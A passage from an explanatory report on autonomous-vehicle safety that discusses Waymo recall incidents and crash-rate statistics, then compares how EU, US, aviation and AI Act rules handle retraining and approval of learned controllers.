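NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes two Waymo cars that hit the same pickup several minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards, at an angle that left it partly in the next lane. Waymo called such a combination of vehicles exceptionally rare. But its cars share their software, so once one had failed, the next was likely to fail in the same way. The statistical guarantees in the previous section assume independent runs, and runs are not independent when cars from one fleet meet the same unusual object.

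The utility pole stood in an alley in Phoenix. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) that four conditions had to coincide:

1. The pole was within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driving surface.
2. The perception software gave it a low damage score, apparently an estimate of how much harm a collision would do.
3. The pole was in the car's intended path, because the car was pulling over.
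4. Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer away.

According to *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a blog post on autonomous vehicle safety, the car that hit the pole could probably have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble. Tests of ordinary driving would then have missed the fault, which was that the car's software gave utility poles a low damage score. The post also criticises Waymo for not explaining how this fault got through reviews, simulation and road tests.

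In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes the collisions with gates and chains to how its system detected the barriers or how it responded to them. Poor detection is plausible for a chain across a road because chains are thin, but the report doesn't show whether that was the cause.

Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles when, in August 2025, the company changed how its software predicted what other road users would do. Each may have seemed reasonable on its own, but the combination was dangerous. After some cars stopped for a school bus, the software classified them as blocking it, and they drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records no collisions.

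Waymo sent out a corrective update in November 2025, but the Austin school district reported at least five later violations, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. Most of the violations it was examining happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

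In April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo immediately responded by keeping its cars away from places and weather with a high risk of flooding on faster roads, while it was still developing the final software remedy. This restriction narrows the assumed operating conditions to ones the system can handle. It can be made within hours, but it depends on forecasting where flooding will occur.

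### The freeway suspension of November 2026

Six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026. On 18 May, seven more drove between traffic cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software failed to recognise the zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The company stopped driverless freeway trips, updated the software and began to resume the trips on 25 June.

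The problem recurred between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo recorded eight incidents in closed lanes, and three more followed on 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. Waymo had restricted its freeway driving on 6 November to avoid closures, as the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong reported in *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, so the last three incidents happened despite the new limits.

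On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It cited three cars that had entered a construction closure and another that had tried to pass police vehicles holding back traffic. The department noted that these incidents followed corrective action for similar ones in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in other states too, its second pause of the year, but kept operating on city streets.

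On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars. One, for closed lanes, had no final remedy yet. The other followed a crash on 8 May at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled, but passing vehicles then hid the officer from view. When the intersection looked clear, the car moved off and hit a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. The software had read the signal correctly but hadn't retained it. Waymo had finished updating the cars for this problem earlier in November.

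The car had detected the relevant object in at least five of the eight problems in the table. The table may undercount undetected objects, because a car that narrowly misses an object it never detected leaves little evidence in its logs.

Better sensors alone wouldn't have fixed those five. A shield might have helped with the school buses, because "stay stopped while the stop arm is out" is an easy rule to write and check once the car has recognised the bus. Closed lanes are harder because they can be completely empty. The lidar monitor of Jackson and colleagues would classify an empty closed lane as clear road, and so would a planner that treats all unseen space as an obstacle. The lane belongs in the unsafe set because workers may step into it, and the car has to infer this from cones and signs.

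### Fewer crashes than human drivers

A system can fail in these ways and still have a good average safety record. Waymo analysed 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 841 crashes, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Those figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. Waymo also found 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

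The human figure is an estimate. Drivers don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo applies a 32 per cent correction to the number of injury crashes in police records. Without the correction, the reduction would still be roughly three-quarters.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, independently studied crashes from 2021 to 2024 in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Companies had to report even trivial contacts involving their automated cars, whereas human drivers often don't report minor crashes. To make the two sets of records comparable, the three researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They accepted a judgment when two of them agreed and discussed the remaining cases.

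By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68 per cent below the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Because there were only 64 crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60 to 76 per cent, allowing for chance alone. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles at a 91 per cent lower rate than human drivers. The difference in overall crash rates varied by city, from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small, according to ConsumerAffairs's *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*.

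The comparison may somewhat overstate Waymo's safety advantage. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with low speed limits, compared with 8 per cent for human drivers. This suggests that its cars drove more on slow streets. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Even so, two analyses with different methods both found large reductions, and only a very large bias could fully account for them.

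### How many miles it takes to show a low death rate

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so it takes far more driving to measure them. If deaths occur at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of none in m miles is

e^(−r·m)

If the true rate were r deaths per mile, the chance of driving m miles without a death would fall to 0.05 when r·m is about 3. As with the 1,000 safe runs in the previous section, that is the point at which a record with no deaths gives 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below r. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one death per 100 million miles, so a fleet needs about 300 million miles without a death to show that it does better. The requirement rises to about 474 million miles if one death occurs and about 630 million if two occur.

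Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the reports they studied, but a fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would still have a 61 per cent chance of driving 50 million miles without one. Clubic reports that even after 271 million miles, Waymo didn't have enough data to analyse fatal crashes separately.

A fleet would need to drive 3 billion miles without a death to show that its death rate is a tenth of the human rate. Waymo added about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace it would take 15 years to drive 3 billion.

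The software wouldn't stay the same for 15 years. The version with the school bus fault was in wide use for about two months in 2025. At the pace of spring 2026, the fleet would drive about 33 million miles in two months and, at its average rate, have about 23 injury crashes. That is enough data to notice if an update doubles the number of injury crashes, but far too little to detect a change in deaths. Miles driven with older software are evidence about the new software's safety only to the extent that the two behave alike.

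Crash rates can also miss dangerous behaviour, such as a car passing a stopped school bus without hitting a child. Streetsblog makes this point in an opinion piece, and adds that crash statistics leave out cars that block emergency services. Both sets of crash statistics cover only ordinary streets, so they don't measure the safety of the freeway driving that California suspended.

Field experience is nevertheless the best way to discover hazards that nobody thought of. An engineer would be unlikely to list a pickup towed backwards at an angle across two lanes. But once the company has corrected its software, we can't tell from the average whether the correction covers the next variation. The problems with closed lanes and school buses both recurred after Waymo had reported a remedy.

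### Formal proofs in deployed systems

There seems to be no public record of a robotaxi in service whose learned controller has a formal safety proof for the whole driving task. Waymo's six recall reports from February 2024 to July 2026 describe software updates, map changes, validation and limits on where the cars may drive, but no mathematical proof. A recall report doesn't have to describe formal methods, so Waymo may still use them internally.

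In Computer Weekly's *Ignite, OST drive to solve autonomous vehicle challenges with AI*, two companies developing software to check whether cars obey traffic law say that manufacturers still lack robust ways to prove safety at scale. Their view fits the public record, though they have a product to sell. Hobbs and colleagues write that neural network controllers are often too complex for rigorous guarantees. They describe runtime assurance, in which the guarantee comes from a layer around the main controller, as the emerging dominant approach in real autonomous systems.

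Auto GCAS is the best-documented example of such a layer in service, but it backs up a human pilot, and the public evidence for it comes mainly from flight tests and crashes it prevented. For learned components, the documented uses of formal guarantees are still trials, such as Sierra Nevada's tests of drone landings with perception contracts.

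## What approval rules require when a system or its surroundings change

When California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, it withdrew permission for one kind of road and left the rest in place.

A change to a system or its surroundings rarely requires complete re-certification, although papers on safety proofs can give that impression. The proofs themselves often do have to be redone almost completely. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, by Fisher, Collins and colleagues, describes certification as a legal assessment rather than a scientific one. It means that the risk is acceptable, not that the system is safe.

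A change to the software, the controller's weights or the *operational design domain* (the stated conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which the system is meant to work) may trigger a renewed approval, and the amount of work involved depends on what the change affects. Meeting an obstacle, such as a box in the road, doesn't trigger one, because the approved machine hasn't changed.

### Obstacles that the approval already covers

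In the European Union, a new type of car needs *type approval*. An authority assesses the design, and the manufacturer may then sell every vehicle built to it. For driverless vehicles, the main text is *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The approval covers obstacles such as debris or a lost load, because the regulation requires the vehicle to detect the risk of hitting "a suddenly appearing obstacle" and to brake or steer to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions.

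The vehicle must also recognise the limits of its operational design domain. If the manufacturer has excluded fog and the vehicle meets it, the vehicle must stop in the safest possible place, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². Braking at that limit from 50 km/h takes about 24 m.

Much depends on whether an obstacle counts as "foreseeable". Nobody can blame a manufacturer for an obstacle that no one could have expected, but it becomes foreseeable once a fleet has met it. The regulation also requires manufacturers to manage new traffic scenarios for as long as the system is in use. A new obstacle can therefore oblige the manufacturer to change the software, and that change may need approval, but the obstacle itself doesn't cancel the existing approval.

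Some collisions are unavoidable, like the one with the box 3 m in front of the corridor robot. In April 2026, China proposed that draft guidance on new UN rules stop listing "collision" as an example of a failure to meet the requirements. One of China's reasons was that road users can appear suddenly, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

The rules are stricter in car parks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lets cars that park themselves drive at up to 30 km/h, but requires them to avoid *all* collisions with road users or obstacles in their path. Some tests put an object behind a curve, so the car must be able to stop within the distance it can see. At 30 km/h, with braking of 4 m/s², it needs nearly 9 m to stop. No moving car can avoid a person who steps out close enough in front of it, so much depends on the pass and fail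 criteria, which the approval authority sets. The manufacturer specifies the smallest object used in these tests, so anything smaller may go untested unless the authority asks for more scenarios.

A car can hit an unfamiliar obstacle, such as a box, even when every part works as designed. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, deals with such hazards. It sorts situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The first collision with an unfamiliar obstacle moves that situation from the unknown hazards to the known ones. Engineers then improve the system or restrict its use, and evaluate it again.

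### Minor and major changes to aircraft

American and European rules divide changes to an approved aircraft design into minor and major. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability, operating characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness, and major otherwise. In Europe, a design company with the right approval can classify changes and approve minor ones itself, while major ones normally need approval from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). A manufacturer needs a new certificate only if the change is so extensive that the authority would have to investigate practically the whole aircraft again.

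For smaller changes, the manufacturer has to work out which parts of the old evidence are affected, a process called *change impact analysis*. This is manageable for conventional aviation software because developers link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. An engineer who changes one braking threshold can follow these links and might find that 12 of 4,000 tests need repeating.

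A neural network has no such links. Retraining it to avoid one new obstacle can change its behaviour anywhere, as with the corridor robot and the post, and comparing the old and new weights doesn't show where.

Engineers can reuse the old tests on a retrained network, but not the old results. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the retrained network fails in fewer than one run in 1,000, they need about 3,000 new runs without a failure, even if the old network completed a million without one.

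Aviation companies still want to use machine learning for problems that conventional engineering can't readily solve. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives the examples of seeing in poor visibility and predicting the best flight path.

The approval rules for such changes are unfinished. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in NPA 2025-07. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to the separate branches of aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap in 2024 that distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing during use.

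A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has worked since 2019 on a standard for machine learning in aircraft, called ED-324 or ARP6983. In slides from August 2025, SAE International (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE has since listed the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Until such standards are final, applicants have to agree on their methods with the authority case by case.

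### Software updates for cars

The European Union and many other countries apply the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), which requires vehicle manufacturers to have a certified process for managing software updates. Before each update, the manufacturer must work out whether the approval documents need changing, whether the old test results still cover the vehicle, and whether any modified function affects the approval. It must also record what the update may affect and confirm that the update has passed verification and validation.

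A manufacturer can change the colour of a menu without a new approval. To release a retrained driving controller, it would probably have to apply to extend the existing approval, because the authority assessed obstacle avoidance with the old controller. According to itemis, a software company, the regulation covers updates installed in a workshop as well as those sent wirelessly.

A working document on AI in vehicles, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, says that regulated safety systems don't learn on the road and that retraining creates a new version, which needs renewed validation, verification and assessment. But under the European Commission's regulation, a manufacturer that seeks a new approval to distinguish software versions must avoid duplicate tests where possible, in agreement with the authority.

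In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The version for countries that use type approval, UN Regulation No 185, was not yet in force in early December. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it counts as adopted six months after that date unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

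The new rules rely more on audits, safety cases and monitoring of vehicles in service than on fixed tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* adds that manufacturers must report critical and significant occurrences to the authorities. These reports can expose gaps in the safety case, so this approach deals with obstacles nobody listed in advance better than a fixed set of tests does.

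It is less clear how large a change must be before the authority reviews the system again. In May 2026, the regulators' plans still listed "system updates and thresholds" among the topics for further work, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

Two voluntary standards help manufacturers build the safety argument, though following either one doesn't give a car legal approval. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, including the data used to train it. UL 4600 sets out what the safety case for an autonomous product should address, and calls for the company to revise the case when the product or its surroundings change.

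### Self-certification in the United States

American federal law has no type approval for cars. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and no standard yet covers the whole task of automated driving. NHTSA acts mainly after vehicles are certified. A company that finds a safety defect must report it within five working days and fix it. If the fix is new software, federal law doesn't require the company to have it approved before release.

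States can add their own conditions. Under the California DMV's proposed text (2025), a manufacturer can deploy driverless cars on public streets only after the department approves its permit application. The industry group AVSC has published a voluntary process for managing the risks of planned and unplanned changes to driverless fleets. NHTSA has asked for public comments on the draft global rules, including how they might relate to future American measures.

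### One retrained controller under both systems

Suppose a driverless shuttle passes a parked van with long planks sticking out the back. The shuttle's sensors detect the planks, but its controller was not trained on such loads. The shuttle drives too close and scrapes one. Nobody has changed the shuttle, so its approval stands. The engineers then retrain the controller with simulated planks.

| Step | European Union | United States |
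|---|---|---|
| Until the new software is ready | The manufacturer must manage the risk, for example by making the shuttles slow down near parked vans | The manufacturer must do the same, and report to NHTSA if this is a safety defect |
| Does the change need approval? | The manufacturer assesses this and applies for an extension if the approval is affected | No federal approval; a state permit may set conditions |
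| What must be redone | Tests of driving and obstacle avoidance, by the manufacturer and, where the approval depends on them, the authority or its test laboratory | Whatever the manufacturer needs to be satisfied that the shuttle is safe |
| What can be reused | Test scenarios, and results for unchanged parts such as the brakes and the data recorder | Whatever the manufacturer can justify |
| Release | After the authority extends the approval, if an extension is needed | When the manufacturer decides |

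If the safety argument includes a barrier certificate for the old controller, the manufacturer also has to redo that proof under either system. Local repair might make the proof quick, but approval would take as long as before. If the repair changes only the certificate, and the shuttle doesn't use the certificate while driving, the software stays the same and the manufacturer only has to update its documents.

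A proof that treats the obstacle's position as a variable, like the one for the train, avoids even that, because the planks' position becomes one more input to approved software. For obstacles that the sensors can measure, this seems the best way to avoid repeating proofs and approvals.

The European system allows someone outside the company to check an update for faults before it reaches public roads, while the American system allows a good fix to reach them sooner. Some of Waymo's first remedies failed, which supports having an outside check, although an assessor might have missed the same faults.

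### Substantial modifications under the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk AI system needs a new *conformity assessment*, a check against the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented don't count as substantial modifications.

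Retraining a system to avoid a new obstacle might count as a modification, but the obstacle's appearance alone does not, since the system hasn't changed. A provider can still plan for retraining without knowing which obstacle will make it necessary. In the original documents, the provider could state what data it will add, which tests the new version must pass, and how far the system's behaviour may change.

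These duties don't apply directly to cars and aircraft, which remain under their own safety laws. The European Commission must, however, take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. EASA's proposal on trustworthy AI results from this arrangement. The Act as adopted in 2024 does apply directly to some machinery, which could include a warehouse robot whose learned controller has a safety function and whose design needs an outside assessment. The maker of such a robot should check the list of products as amended in 2026.

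An amendment postponed the duties until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

### Approving a plan of changes

The AI Act's exception resembles one for medical devices in the United States. Since the end of 2022, the law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application.

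For a robot, the plan could be the repair procedure. The authority would approve the verifier, the model of the robot, the maximum size of a repair region and the rule that no new controller runs until the verifier has accepted it. Each repair would then produce a proof that an inspector could check later. This is an attractive use of formal verification because the authority wouldn't have to trust the training.

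However, the authority would be approving software that doesn't exist yet. The verifier can reject a bad controller, but it can't detect that the perception system has underestimated the obstacle's size or that the floor is wet. A plan would have to specify how the robot checks these assumptions and when it must stop and wait for a person.

GlobalAutoRegs describes a proposal before a UN working group for an "AI Management System", which would regulate AI in vehicles through a company's processes instead of technical requirements. An authority could then audit how the company collects data and develops its models. Good processes make good software more likely, but auditing them doesn't show whether the current version of the software stops for obstacles such as planks.

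### Permission that grows with experience

Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, want regulators to stop treating approval as a single decision. An authority would approve pairs, each consisting of a use and a context, and revise the list as evidence comes in. Testing would have three stages, and a system could move back as well as forward:

1. In the laboratory, engineers build a model of the system and check that its parts do what they should.
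2. In closely supervised real surroundings, they look for conditions in which it fails.
3. In normal use, they monitor reliability and whether the system does what its users expect.

Their example is a delivery drone that must land on the spot if it loses its radio connection, and could hit a delivery robot when it does. In the model, the chance of losing the connection is a parameter with no fixed value. Suppose a flight has 20 steps, and one forced landing in 100 hits the robot. If the drone loses its connection in one step out of 1,000, as it might in a suburb, the risk per flight is about 0.02 per cent. In a city, where concrete weakens the signal, it might lose the connection in one step out of 50, and the risk would rise to about 0.4 per cent. If the limit were 0.1 per cent, the authority would allow flights in the suburb but not in the city. If the designers then make the drone land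 only on roofs, where there are no delivery robots, the authority can reconsider flights in the city.

Bakirtzis and colleagues compare this with the staged approval of drugs. The comparison is useful, but engineers may retrain a controller between stages, whereas a drug stays the same from one trial to the next. Experience with the old controller may not apply to the new one. The second stage also involves deliberately looking for failures in real surroundings, so somebody has to decide how much risk bystanders should bear. The list of contexts may be incomplete, and if nobody has thought of cranes, city flights will be approved without considering them.

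California's freeway ban on Waymo already worked somewhat like this.

### Systems that check their own certification

Fisher and colleagues propose that the machine check whether it is still within the limits of its approval. They call this *self-certification*, which is unrelated to the American practice of the same name. The machine carries a *safety model*, taken from its safety case, that lists the assumptions and limits behind the approval, and a *self model* that describes how each component should behave. If a sensor is meant to report 20 times a second but its rate drops to 10, the machine can diagnose a fault and then ignore the sensor, change its task or call an operator.

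The machine can't renew its own approval, but can only detect that it has left the approved limits or is about to leave them, and keep the problem from getting worse. European rules apply a simple version of this idea by requiring a driverless vehicle to recognise the limits of its operational design domain.

Like any runtime monitor, this one can miss hazards that its safety model leaves out. Fisher and colleagues themselves point out that current certification often assumes engineers can identify a fixed, finite set of hazards beforehand, which may be false for complex autonomous systems. A safety model taken from a safety case built on that assumption has the same gaps, so the monitor will detect the slow sensor but perhaps not the planks.

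### Approving the parts separately

The proof of a Simplex design does not depend on how the main controller behaves, so an authority could approve a verified shield once and let the company retrain the controller freely. This would remove most of the repeated approval work. ASTM F3269, an industry standard for aircraft, describes how to bound a complex function in this way.

This approach works only if the shield covers every hazard that matters and doesn't depend on the part that changes. A shield that uses the same retrained perception network as the controller needs a new assessment too. *Science of Safe AI* calls for new kinds of certification for systems in which perception and control are intertwined, such as an autopilot that uses camera images. Parts that are safe separately can also interact badly, as two features of Waymo's software did around school buses.

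### Where authorities accept proofs

Authorities accept formal proofs as evidence about ordinary software. The aviation software standard DO-178C has a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, which the FAA and EASA recognise. A manufacturer can replace some reviews and tests with a proof that code meets its requirements, but still has to test the software on the aircraft's computer. The European railway standard EN 50128 strongly recommends formal methods for the most safety-critical software, and engineers used them for the driverless trains on Paris Metro line 14, which opened in 1998.

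Formal proofs show that a program meets its specification, but the specification may still be wrong for the conditions the system meets. No authority seems to have accepted a proof as the main evidence that a learned controller is safe in open surroundings. EASA and Collins Aerospace studied formal methods for neural networks in 2023, but their example network estimates how much longer a bearing will last.

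The new UN rules do not appear to rule out a formal safety proof. A safety case needs claims, arguments and evidence, and a proof can serve as evidence, although Connected Automated Driving mentions only simulation, track tests and real-world tests as methods. The European application form has an entry for the uncertainty of the results, where a manufacturer using a proof would have to list the proof's assumptions.
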